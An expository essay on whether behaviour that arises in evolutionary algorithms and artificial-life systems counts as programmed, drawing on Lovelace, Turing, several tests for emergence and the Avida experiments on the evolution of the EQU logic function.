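# Is behaviour that emerges in evolved systems truly unprogrammed? The part played by fitness, encoding and environment

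## What designers set in an evolved system, and what "unprogrammed" can mean

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that copies candidate solutions with random changes and lets some leave more copies than others. Engineers use these programs to find designs that they cannot easily work out by hand. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in man-made systems, use them to watch evolution under conditions they control. The candidates may be strings of digits, robot controllers, electronic circuits or small programs that copy themselves. After many rounds of copying, the population often shows behaviour that nobody typed in. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour only follows from what the designers put into the system or is new in a sense that matters. They disagree partly because "programmed" can mean several different things, and partly because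 the designers of an evolved system make more choices than the word "evolved" suggests.

### A robot with six letters

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that evolution happens wherever copying, variation and differences in success occur together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, cites him to make the point that the material does not matter, so evolution can happen in a computer.

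A simulated robot starts on square 0 of a long row of squares and makes six moves. Its genome, the string that the program copies, has six letters, one per move, each either L for left or R for right. Food pellets lie on squares 1, 2, 5 and 6. The robot eats any pellet on a square it steps onto, and a new pellet appears there as soon as the robot leaves. The designer added this regrowth so that she wouldn't have to refill the row for each new robot. She wants a robot that travels along the row collecting food, so she scores each robot by the number of pellets it eats.

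The program starts with ten copies of LLLLLL, a robot that walks away from the food and scores 0. In each round it scores all ten robots, deletes the five lowest scorers (breaking ties at random) and makes two copies of each survivor to form the next ten. Each letter in a copy has a one-in-ten chance of flipping.

Eventually a flip produces RLLLLL. This robot eats one pellet on square 1 before moving off to the left, which is enough to beat its rivals and leave copies. A further flip gives RRLLLL, which scores 3 because the robot crosses square 1 again on its way back, and the pellet there has regrown. RRLRLL scores 5. RRLRLR scores 6, more than any of the other 63 possible genomes. Its robot walks to square 2, then steps back and forth between squares 1 and 2. The robot the designer had in mind, RRRRRR, walks down the whole row and scores 4.

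### What the designer fixes

According to *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021), any evolutionary algorithm must specify at least a way to turn genomes into candidates, a way to evaluate them and a way to reproduce them. In practice the designer also sets the world the candidates live in, the organism or population that starts the run, and when the run stops.

The evaluation is usually a fitness function, a rule written by the designer that scores each candidate, for example by counting pellets, and so determines which ones reproduce. Other systems have no written score and rely on implicit selection, in which whatever manages to copy itself under the rules of the world persists. Lehman and colleagues describe the digital organisms in such systems as competing for limited resources such as processor time or storage space. The pellet world could work this way too if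 a robot copied itself after every third pellet and the row held only ten robots. The program would then not rank the robots, but the designer would still have set how many pellets a copy requires and how many robots the row can hold.

The encoding, or genome representation, is the scheme by which a genome becomes a body, program or controller. The robot has a direct encoding, in which each letter sets one move. A generative encoding uses a compact rule to build the whole. For example, the robot's genome might have only two letters, which the program repeats three times, so that RL becomes RLRLRL. Changing one letter then changes three moves, and only four walks are possible instead of 64. Hannun cites early research on neural networks in which an indirect encoding of this general kind solved harder problems than a direct one, and solved them much faster.

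The environment is everything in which the program tests a candidate: physics, objects, resources, test inputs and other candidates. In the example, it includes the pellet positions and the regrowth. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) point out in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* that an animal's traits depend on its genes and surroundings together, whereas most genetic algorithms (the branch of the family that evolves explicit genomes) build the same candidate from the same genome whatever the surroundings.

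The variation operator is the procedure that makes changed copies, for example by flipping letters. An operator that only swapped neighbouring letters could never change LLLLLL, because there is no R to move, but it could turn LLRRRR into the winning RRLRLR, which has the same number of each letter. The organisms an operator can produce therefore depend on the starting organism. Designers who want to reduce this effect usually scatter a random first population across the space of possibilities. Vié and colleagues warn that the representation, the objective and the initial population can each bias the search.

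Even the length of the run can affect what an observer sees. If the pellets did not regrow, RRLLLL would score 2, and its robot would reach a third pellet, on square 5, only after three more flips, the first two of which would bring no gain. An experimenter who stopped early would report that the robots evolve to turn back at square 2, while one who waited would probably report that they march.

Designers can specify much less than this, but they must always specify something. Hannun describes an approach called emergent evolution, in which the designer supplies no rule of replication and hopes that self-copying things will arise by themselves. The designer must still specify the possible states of the world and the rules for how one state leads to another. It is therefore accepted that designers contribute something in every case, and the debate is about what follows from that.

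### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The argument is about a century older than the technique. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

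The objection fits the pellet robot well, because each step in the rise of RRLRLR follows from rules that the designer wrote. The "random" mutations don't weaken the objection. Programs of this kind normally generate them with a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same run exactly.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) took up the objection in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He considered a variant, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines surprised him very often, largely because he calculated in a hurry and took risks. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind, and that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this mistake. The robot's designer knew about the row, the pellets and the regrowth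 rule, but she did not foresee the back-and-forth walk. Lehman and colleagues add a result from theoretical computer science, that many programs have outcomes nobody can predict without running them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that whoever writes the rules must know what they will produce, but Lovelace probably did not think so. In the same notes she remarked that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked out beforehand. One could even invent arbitrary laws and have the engine produce numbers from them that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. She still called such results the execution of orders. Her claim therefore already allowed for unknown results, and surprise does not refute it.

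Bringsjord and colleagues renewed the objection in 2001, calling Turing's response "mysterious" at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* summarises their view in a passage that the news site Mind Matters (2020) reprinted. The critics accept that computers do things people did not intend, because programmers are not clever or careful enough or because hardware occasionally fails, but they deny that any computer has originated something in this way.

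Turing expected his critic to reply that the surprise was probably due to a creative act in the observer's mind, and to give the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether a machine, a book or another person causes it. This is a fair objection to applying one standard to machines and another to people, but it leaves open where the surprising thing came from.

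Turing was bolder in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast in May 1951. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that people had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. But this makes origination depend on what the observer expected. A designer who had scored all 64 genomes on paper beforehand would not credit the robot with originating the back-and-forth walk, but a careless designer watching the same run would have to.

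Turing's better reply comes near the end of the 1950 paper, in his discussion of learning machines. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections (2008)* argues that his answer to Lovelace is best understood in light of that passage. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, and he compared the search for a good child machine to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The machine's teacher will often know very little about what goes on inside it. Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine's rules of operation cannot change if they fully describe how it will react. He answered that the rules changed by learning are humbler and more temporary. In the pellet world, the instructions for scoring, deleting and copying stay the same while the six letters change.

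This shifts the argument from what people expect to who composed the behaviour, which seems more promising. But in Turing's comparison the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection, so a sceptic can still ask how much of the result came from that judgement.

### Five questions in one

Calling a behaviour "programmed" can mean that some instruction specifies it. No line of the designer's program specifies that the robot should turn round at square 2. The winning genome does, move by move, but that genome arose through copying errors and deletions. If the designer had started the population with RRLRLR, the robot would walk the same way, but the designer would have written the behaviour.

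Whether anyone foresaw the behaviour is a separate question, and the answer depends on the person and the information they had. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict new ones. Someone who could read the program would have had a better chance. Lehman and colleagues treat surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened, which may be why the back-and-forth walk looks obvious now.

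Whether a behaviour was intended is a separate question from whether it was written or foreseen. Our designer wanted a robot that travels. A colleague who wanted a sentry to patrol two squares could work out the scores in advance and run the same program. The behaviour would be unwritten in both cases, but the colleague would have foreseen and intended it, while our designer did neither. The code and the robot are the same in both cases, so inspecting the system alone could not show whether the behaviour was foreseen or intended.

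People also say "programmed" when they mean that the behaviour depends on something the designer chose. Such a claim needs to name the choice, because behaviour can depend on some choices much more than on others. Here it depends on the regrowth, without which RRLRLR scores only 2 and marching scores highest, with 4. It depends much less on the starting organism. A single flip turns RRRRRR into RRLRRR, which also scores 4, and a second flip turns that into RRLRLR.

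In the most demanding sense, a behaviour is unprogrammed only if it lies outside the set of possibilities that the designer fixed. Back-and-forth walking fails this test because it is one of 64 possible sequences, none of which makes the robot jump. Almost no behaviour evolved in software passes, but this result is not very informative. A genome of 300 letters, each with two possible values, has about 2 × 10^90 sequences, and knowing that the outcome will be among them gives no idea which one it will be. The answer is less obvious when candidates run on physical equipment, which may have properties the designer never listed.

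### Changing one choice at a time

Experiments bear most directly on dependence. Experimenters change one design choice, keep the rest fixed and compare how often the behaviour appears. If the change removes a component, the experiment is called an ablation. Mutation is random, so a single run of each version proves little, and experimenters repeat both many times. Suppose back-and-forth walking takes over in 95 of 100 runs with regrowth and in 2 of 100 without it. The design dependence on regrowth, meaning the change in the behaviour's frequency, is then 93 percentage points.

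Some design choices cannot be removed. Every evolved robot needs an encoding, so an experimenter can only replace one encoding with another. The result compares only those two encodings, and a third might give a different answer.

Interaction between choices is a more serious limit. The pellet world shows it when both the regrowth and the encoding vary:

| Encoding | Do pellets regrow? | Score for marching | Best score for back-and-forth walking |
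|---|---|---|---|
| Six letters, one per move | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| Six letters, one per move | No | 4 | 2 |
| Two letters, repeated three times | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Two letters, repeated three times | No | 4 | 1 |

Back-and-forth walking wins only in the top row, and either removing the regrowth or switching to the two-letter encoding is enough to make it lose. Dividing the credit according to these results would therefore mean giving all of it to the regrowth and also all of it to the encoding. An even split would be a convention that isn't derived from the runs.

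The opposite error, missing a real dependence, is also possible. Suppose the designer had also installed a timer that refills every empty square after each move. Removing only the timer would change nothing, because the squares would still regrow their pellets, and removing only the regrowth would change nothing, because the timer would still refill the squares. Each ablation would show no dependence, although the behaviour would disappear if both were removed together. Varying choices in combination reveals such dependences, but the number of runs rises quickly. Ten choices with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs its own hundred runs.

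## Tests for calling a behaviour emergent

Researchers in artificial life often call behaviour that nobody wrote into the system "emergent", and several people have proposed tests for when the word applies. These tests compare a behaviour with what somebody knows or could work out about the system. They need far fewer runs than ablations, which compare it with what other versions of the system do.

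### Surprise in someone who knows the design

*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) complains that the word "emergence" has become an excuse. Researchers who see simulated creatures behaving oddly may report "emergent behaviour" without looking for the cause, whereas a programmer would debug a bank's accounting software if it behaved oddly. The paper proposes a certificate of emergence that the field could award, modelled on Turing's test for intelligence.

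The test involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person. The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in a design language, L1. The observer knows the design fully but describes the running system's overall behaviour in a different language, L2. The behaviour counts as emergent if the observer is surprised by it because the link between the two descriptions is not obvious. Since people are easy to surprise, the test depends on how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to trace the behaviour back to the local interactions.

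A simulated wasp colony passes the test for emergence. Each wasp moves about a three-dimensional grid and places bricks by following a table of responses to arrangements of nearby bricks. The observer knows the table but describes whole nests in terms of their architecture, and still marvels at how closely they resemble real ones. Langton's ant also passes. It walks on a grid of black and white cells. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a repeating strip of constant width that extends indefinitely.

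Luc Steels described a robot that follows walls, although its controller contains only two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. He called the wall-following emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses the property of being equally far from the wall, so describing the behaviour requires a new category. Ronald and colleagues agree that the controller and the wall-following are described in different languages, but the robot fails their test of emergence because anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily work out what it will do, so the result is not surprising.

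In 1987 simulated birds amazed people by flocking. Each bird steered to avoid crowding its neighbours, to match their average heading and to stay near their average position, and the flock as a whole parted around obstacles and joined up again. Ronald and colleagues consider this to have been a clear case of emergence at the time, but they think it may no longer pass the test, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. The birds still follow the same three rules, so only the observers have changed. Two researchers can therefore apply the test correctly to the same system and reach opposite verdicts, and a system that once passed can fail later as the field learns more. Researchers can partly guard against this by writing down their expectations before the run, which fits Cariani's idea of emergence as a departure from an observer's model.

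Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply the test to evolved robots and count behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and following walls as emergent. Evolved wall-following therefore passes the test, although wall-following that an engineer assembles from two simpler behaviours does not, because the engineer cannot easily trace the evolved version to sensor readings and motor actions. They also imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors. The robot removes 72 per cent of the litter it finds, but she can offer only partial descriptions and educated guesses about how it does so. They call her reaction "unsurprising surprise" because she had planned for a robot that works without her knowing how.

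The test seems to leave out part of the design. Ronald and Sipper count the robot's basic sensations and actions as L1, and they remark that the fitness function is usually in L2 terms. But the designer also writes the fitness function. If she scores robots by the time they spend near a wall, her program already describes roughly what she will see and leaves out only how the robot will do it. Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, gives examples that avoid this difficulty. Evolved computer programs, for instance, tend to bloat, accumulating code that contributes nothing to their scores, although nobody explicitly selects for it.

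### Whether surprise only shows poor analysis

The roboticist Arkin accepted in a 1998 book that robots built from simple behaviours often surprise their designers. In a passage quoted by Ronald and colleagues, he asked whether the surprise arises because of a shortcoming in the analysis of the building blocks and their coordination, "or because of something else". For Steels's robot, the shortcoming is enough to explain the surprise, and judging that its behaviour fails the test for emergence in effect concedes Arkin's point.

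Arkin also asked why nobody can predict exactly how such robots will behave in the world, given that the functions coordinating their behaviours are algorithms and "contain no surprises". His wording suggests that surprise may come from the robot's environment as well as from bad analysis of the program. A designer may understand the algorithm completely and still know too little about the floor and the lighting.

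The game designer Chris Crawford writes in *Emergence*, an essay on his website Erasmatazz, that a system is buggy if it behaves in ways its designer did not anticipate. If his car steered left when he tried to go right, he would take it to a repair shop. He argues that restricting the word "emergence" to desirable surprises doesn't help, because a designer who cannot anticipate a behaviour cannot know beforehand that it will be desirable, and software can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right. He suggests that emergence occurs when designers write code at a higher level of abstraction than they understand.

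This is a reasonable rule for cars, whose buyers know exactly what the steering should do. It fits evolution less well, because people often use evolution when they cannot specify the solution in advance. Crawford's word "bug" also covers both unforeseen and unintended behaviour, but the pellet robot's walk is a bug only to a designer who wanted something else. Crawford himself tests an interactive story by running it hundreds of times under slightly different conditions and studying the statistics, rather than relying on reading his code. That is good practice, but it suggests that even a designer who thinks abstractly has to run some systems to find out what they do.

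Ronald and Sipper reach a similar practical conclusion from the opposite attitude to emergence. They want any product that relies on emergent technology to face a stringent review of its testing before launch, because its makers have no well-understood theory for predicting where it will fail.

### Derivable, but only by simulation

A reply to Arkin needs unpredictability that better analysis would not remove. Some definitions try to provide it without referring to an observer. Gershenson, in *Emergence in artificial life*, treats emergence as information present at one scale and absent at another, which keeps the gap between L1 and L2 but no longer requires surprise.

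In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) gives a more exact definition for systems made of small parts whose states change according to a rule. A large-scale property of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, applying the rule step by step. The external conditions include the starting state and every chance event, so random mutation does not affect whether a result is derivable.

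His main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A block of four living cells never changes, and a five-cell "glider" moves diagonally across the grid for ever if nothing is in its way. But another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows without limit is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region 51 by 109 cells.

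The rule and the five cells completely determine this outcome. To predict it without working through all 1,103 steps, we would need a shortcut, such as the formula that gives a thrown ball's height after three seconds without first finding its height after two. Nobody has such a formula for the R pentomino. Bedau insists that the obstacle would remain even for a being with unlimited powers of calculation, who would get through the steps faster than we do but could not skip them.

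Bedau admits that he knows no proof that determining the R pentomino's fate requires simulation, and he rests the claim on empirical support. A more general result also supports him. Conway showed that gliders and other Life patterns can act as logic gates and together form a universal computer. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, so none can decide for every Life pattern whether it will stabilise.

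His other example is an evolving system, a model by Norman Packard in which agents search a grid for resources and their genes determine how they respond to what they sense. Selection is implicit, in that agents survive and reproduce if they find enough resources. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, populations did best just below a critical band of rates, roughly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The experimenters then gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. In a typical run, the rates fell until they clustered around that band, but they wandered in control runs where selection did not act on the new gene. When the experimenters scrambled all the behavioural genes at step 333,333, the average mutation rate rose sharply and later returned to its old level.

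Nobody wrote a target rate into this model, but the experimenters expected the rate to fall as it did, because they had reasoned from earlier runs that such rates best balance keeping old strategies against trying new ones. Bedau still counts the fall as weakly emergent, since nobody could derive it from the model's rules without simulation. A behaviour can therefore be weakly emergent even when people foresee it, provided they do so from experience with the system.

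The definition is only as clear as the idea of simulation, which is itself imprecise. People who run the R pentomino do not update every cell of an infinite grid, because they reason that empty regions stay empty. A run also cannot show by itself, however long it is, that growth has stopped for good. Someone has to recognise at step 1,103 that the remaining patterns will stand still or blink for ever. The derivation is therefore partly simulation and partly ordinary analysis. A defender can answer that nobody would have known where to apply the analysis without first running the steps. This seems right, but it does not settle how much analysis a derivation may contain before it stops being a simulation.

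The choice of parts causes a similar problem. An investor is a small part in a model of a market but a large system in a model of a brain. If modellers may divide a system however they like, whether a property needs simulation may depend on how they divide it, which would bring back some of the dependence on people that Bedau wanted to remove.

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, tries to strengthen the case for objectivity with a result from complexity theory. Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1992) studied sets of simple automata that change state together. At each step a shared signal, 0 or 1, selects which of two rules they follow, and the signal depends on how many automata are in each state. One can predict the system efficiently if the rule for the signal treats all states alike, for example by checking only whether they are equally common, but if it singles out particular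 states, the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for such problems, although nobody has proved it.

This is probably the best available reply to Arkin, because on that assumption some unpredictability remains however good the analysis is. But it concerns whole classes of systems and does not show that any particular evolutionary run lacks a shortcut.

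Huneman also applies the label "emergent" to processes, and only secondarily to their results. A row of blinking cells may come from a rule so simple that you can predict the row by knowing whether the step is odd or even, or from a long simulation of how local customs form that must be run in full to get the result. Only the second row is emergent, although the two look identical. The same distinction separates an evolved RRLRLR from one that the designer typed in.

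A process with no shortcut to its result can also end in noise, which few people would call emergent. Huneman proposes to exclude most such cases with mathematical filters that detect regular regions in the output and the moving boundaries between them.

Huneman also replies to a sceptical argument by the social modeller Joshua Epstein. Epstein argues that a beehive only seems to be more than its bees, because a full description of a bee includes its rules for dealing with other bees, and anyone who models those rules correctly will also reproduce the hive. On this argument, either nothing emerges in such models or everything does. Huneman answers that Epstein counts a result as "deduced" when it comes from simply letting the agents act. Everything in a simulation can be deduced in that sense, but only some of it can be deduced in the stronger sense of getting from an earlier overall state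 to a later one without running the steps in between.

### The Lovelace Test

None of this refutes Lovelace, who allowed that a machine could produce results nobody had worked out. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted a test that demands more than surprise. They thought Turing's test encouraged trickery, because the people who build conversation programs know they have only fooled the judges. A system passes their Lovelace Test only if its designer cannot account for how it produced its output.

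According to *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), neither the designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources must be able to explain the output in terms of the system's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) includes the condition that the output come from processes the system could repeat, and the magazine Vice notes that a hardware fluke does not count. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* (2022), the engineer Robert Marks writes that unexpected results are common, and that the question is whether the programmer can explain them in hindsight.

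Whether any evolved system passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. If replaying the run is enough, nothing that evolves in ordinary software passes, because the designer has the code and the seed and can follow every mutation and deletion up to the final genome. The condition about repeatable processes makes passing even harder, because the designer can usually replay a process that the system can repeat. On this reading, a pocket calculator and an evolved walking creature fail for the same reason. Marks would probably accept that result, since he holds that a program's answers always result from its programming, but a test that every program fails cannot distinguish evolved behaviour from any other kind.

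If an explanation has to be something a person can follow, evolved systems can pass the Lovelace Test for a time. The engineer with the litter robot could replay its evolution and still not understand how it cleans. Bedau likewise notes that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey. Whether a system passes also depends on the level of explanation required. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper imagine a neural network that recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but 2.3 per cent at the entrance to a city hall. Its engineer traces the failure to a change in lighting but cannot explain it in terms of neurons and connection weights, which is the level the Lovelace Test requires.

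A behaviour passes such a test only until someone analyses the system well enough. Software evolution leaves a complete record to analyse, so the behaviour of any evolved program seems likely to fail the test eventually. Circuits evolved on physical chips may be an exception.

According to *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020), programs that learn from examples to generate images or text come closer to passing because no background expert is behind their output. But the paper also requires a system to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the work as its own, which would rule out the evolved robots.

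### The pellet robot under the three tests

An observer may at first be puzzled when the pellet robot steps back and forth between two squares, but the regrowth rule explains the behaviour once she thinks about it. The robot therefore probably fails Ronald and colleagues' test, as Steels's robot did.

Under Bedau's definition, the answer depends on which fact is in question. We can show that RRLRLR is the best genome without a simulation, because six moves can collect at most six pellets, the first two moves must be to the right, and after that only steps between squares 1 and 2 land on food every time. But there is probably no way to find the round in which RRLRLR first appears in a particular run except by running the program. The robot clearly fails the Lovelace Test, since its designer could give the explanation above.

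Ronald and colleagues' test measures whether a particular observer did not foresee a behaviour and still finds it hard to trace. Its requirement of two languages bears on whether the behaviour is unwritten, but only loosely when the fitness function already describes the behaviour. Weak emergence sets a stricter standard for "unforeseen", requiring that nobody could have derived the behaviour from the rules without running them. The Lovelace Test concerns whether the behaviour remains unexplained to the system's builders. All three leave out what the designer intended.

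These tests also leave out design dependence, because each treats the design as a whole. Removing the regrowth would change which walk wins, but the robot would still fail the Lovelace Test, and finding the round in which the winner first appeared would probably still require a simulation. The experiments on Packard's model do measure a dependence, since mutation rates fell when selection acted on them and wandered when it did not. But Bedau could have called the fall weakly emergent without running the controls.

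## Avida: a logic function that appeared only when simpler ones were rewarded

Avida is a software world in which short programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for processor time. Its forerunner, Tierra, was also a world of self-copying programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how a complicated function can evolve. They repeated the experiment under different rewards to find out what the function depended on. Both sides of the dispute about what designers put into an evolved system now cite their results.

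### The ancestor and the rewards

Each population starts as 3,600 copies of one hand-written program, the ancestor, which is 50 instructions long. Fifteen of the instructions copy the program, and the other 35 are repeats of a filler instruction, nop-C, that does nothing when executed. During copying, each instruction has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another, and the copy has a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. The new copy lands in its parent's cell or a neighbouring one and replaces whatever was there, so programs that copy themselves faster take over the grid.

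Mutation draws on a set of 26 instructions. Most of them move numbers about, do arithmetic or control copying, and only one, nand, is a logic operator. It compares two strings of 32 binary digits position by position and gives 0 where both strings have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. A program can read in two strings, work on them and output a result. If the output is correct in all 32 positions for one of nine logic functions, the program receives more processor time and so copies itself faster. The reward doubles with each nand operation that the function needs:

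| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the single input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | at least one input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
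| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs agree | 5 | 32 |

A program earns each reward only once in its life, and the rewards multiply together. Selection in Avida is partly implicit, since programs persist by copying themselves, but the designers wrote the reward table that scores them.

The experiment concerned EQU, the hardest of the nine functions, which returns a 1 wherever its two inputs agree. It can be built from nand operations alone. If the inputs are 0011 and 0101, their nand is 1110. Nand of 1110 with each input gives 1101 and 1011, and nand of those two gives 0110, which has a 1 wherever the inputs differ. Nand of 0110 with itself flips every digit and gives 1001, which is EQU. The intermediate results include NAND, OR_N and XOR, all of which earn rewards. Lenski and colleagues used 19 instructions when they wrote this procedure by hand. No single mutation of the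 ancestor produces even the simplest function.

### Removing the rewards

The experimenters kept everything else the same and changed only which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 reward schemes, which cover every way of leaving out the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. Each scheme was run on ten populations, and EQU evolved in at least one of them under every scheme. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent may be due to chance, since a drop at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the missing rewards made no difference.

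The 50 failures in the last row are much harder to attribute to chance. These populations had more opportunities to succeed, because their programs tended to stay shorter and reproduce faster. They tried 21.5 million genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that could earn all nine rewards.

Removing all eight rewards gives EQU a design dependence of 46 percentage points. The rewards can substitute for one another, much as the regrowth rule and the timer did in the pellet world, so an experimenter who removed only one or two at a time might conclude that EQU barely depends on them.

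### A harmful mutation that proved necessary

Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry, so the researchers could trace every mutation on the way to EQU. *Supplementary Information for Nature article* (2003), published with the paper, lists the steps for one population. A step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent, and EQU first appeared at the 111th. Of these 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

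At step 110, a filler instruction changed into one that records a position in memory as a number. The program could no longer perform NAND, and its fitness halved. Only two organisms ever had this genotype. At step 111, an input-output instruction changed into one that stores a number, and the program could now perform EQU. It also lost AND, so a reward of 32 replaced a reward of 4, and its fitness rose eightfold.

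The harmful mutation might have come just before a very good one by chance. To check this, Lenski and colleagues undid it in the first program that performed EQU, and EQU disappeared, so the program depended on a mutation that had badly harmed its parent. They repeated the check in the other successful populations. In five of the 23, the last mutation before the decisive one had been harmful, and in three of those five, undoing it destroyed EQU.

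The ancestors of the EQU program in the case study had also never earned the reward for XOR, even though the shortest procedure for EQU goes through XOR. A designer would probably have thought that stage essential. Across the 23 populations, the immediate parents of the first EQU programs could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one parent.

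The programs varied widely. The first EQU performers were between 49 and 356 instructions long, and their lineages had taken between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU. Each had between 17 and 43 instructions that it could not lose without losing EQU. Hoppe, who defended the experiment in *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014) on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, counts 23 different ways of performing EQU, none of them the 19-instruction procedure the researchers wrote by hand.

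### Making the rewards smaller

Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, varied the size of the rewards as well as their presence. They used a later version of Avida with an ancestor of 100 instructions. In 20 runs without rewards for logic, mutation alone produced seven of the nine functions, four of them in every run. No function spread to more than 4 per cent of a population, and XOR and EQU never appeared. Mutation could therefore produce the simpler functions without selection, which mainly kept and spread them so that later mutations could build on them.

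The experimenters then gave all nine functions the same reward and varied its size. They counted a function as evolved if at least half the population could perform it at the end. An average of 5.8 functions evolved when each function raised fitness by 25 per cent. None evolved when the gain was 7.5 per cent or less, and populations that had already evolved the functions lost them. Avida's usual rewards raise fitness by between 100 and 3,100 per cent.

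Nelson and Sanford conclude that such rewards are far too large to represent biology. Under Avida's usual settings, average fitness rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations, whereas the growth rate of the bacterium *E. coli* rose by about 48 per cent over the same number of generations in a laboratory experiment. This is a strong objection to using the speed of evolution in Avida, or its fitness gains, as estimates for living things.

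Their threshold of 7.5 per cent does not necessarily apply at other mutation rates. They attribute the failures mainly to random drift, but copying errors could explain many of them. If a function needs ten of a program's 100 instructions, roughly 8 per cent of copies would lose it at their rate of 0.85 mutations per copy, enough to cancel a 7.5 per cent advantage in a population of any size. The 2003 ancestor had only about 0.225 mutations per copy, so smaller rewards might have been enough there. Nelson and Sanford tested a lower mutation rate only with the large rewards.

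When every function in the reward table doubled fitness, the average final fitness was 180 times the ancestor's. Performing all nine functions would have multiplied fitness by 512, so most of them probably evolved even though the harder ones were rewarded no more than the easy ones. The average does not show whether EQU was among them.

### Active information

The experiment attracted attention from proponents of intelligent design, who hold that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. One of them, Michael Behe, calls a system irreducibly complex if it consists of several interacting parts and stops working without any one of them. He regards such systems as a serious problem for natural selection. Hoppe points out that the program in the case study meets this definition, because removing any one of 35 instructions destroys EQU. Robert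 Pennock, one of Avida's researchers, later testified about the work in a court case over intelligent design in the schools of Dover, Pennsylvania.

In *Deconstructing Avida*, Dembski (2009) complained that the researchers had set out to refute Behe without citing him. He also announced a conference paper he had written in reply with Winston Ewert and the engineer Robert Marks. The three developed the argument in a book, *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017), which according to its preface has profound implications for religious apologetics. Their motives don't make the argument wrong, and much of it concerns Avida itself.

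They measure the help a search receives by its active information, log₂(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the probability that blind search succeeds and *q* is the probability that the assisted search succeeds in the same number of tries. Each doubling of the probability of success adds one bit.

Suppose a ticking watch lies in one of 1,023 boxes in a row, and a searcher may open ten of them. A searcher who hears nothing and opens boxes at random has a 10/1,023 chance of finding it, or about 1 in 102. A searcher with good hearing can tell at each box whether the ticking comes from the left or the right. She opens the middle box, then the middle box of the half that contains the watch, and so on, and always finds it within ten tries. The active information is log₂(1/(10/1,023)), or about 6.7 bits. If she misjudged the sound so often that she succeeded only half the time, the active information would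 be about 5.7 bits.

The critics estimate that about one in a trillion random Avida programs of 85 instructions performs EQU, so finding it with a single blind guess is a 39.9-bit problem. At that rate, a blind search through 12.2 million programs would find EQU with a probability of about 0.000012, whereas 46 per cent of the populations with all rewards found it in the 2003 experiments. The active information, which measures the help that evolution received, is therefore log₂(0.46/0.000012), or about 15 bits. This figure is approximate because the evolving programs varied in length.

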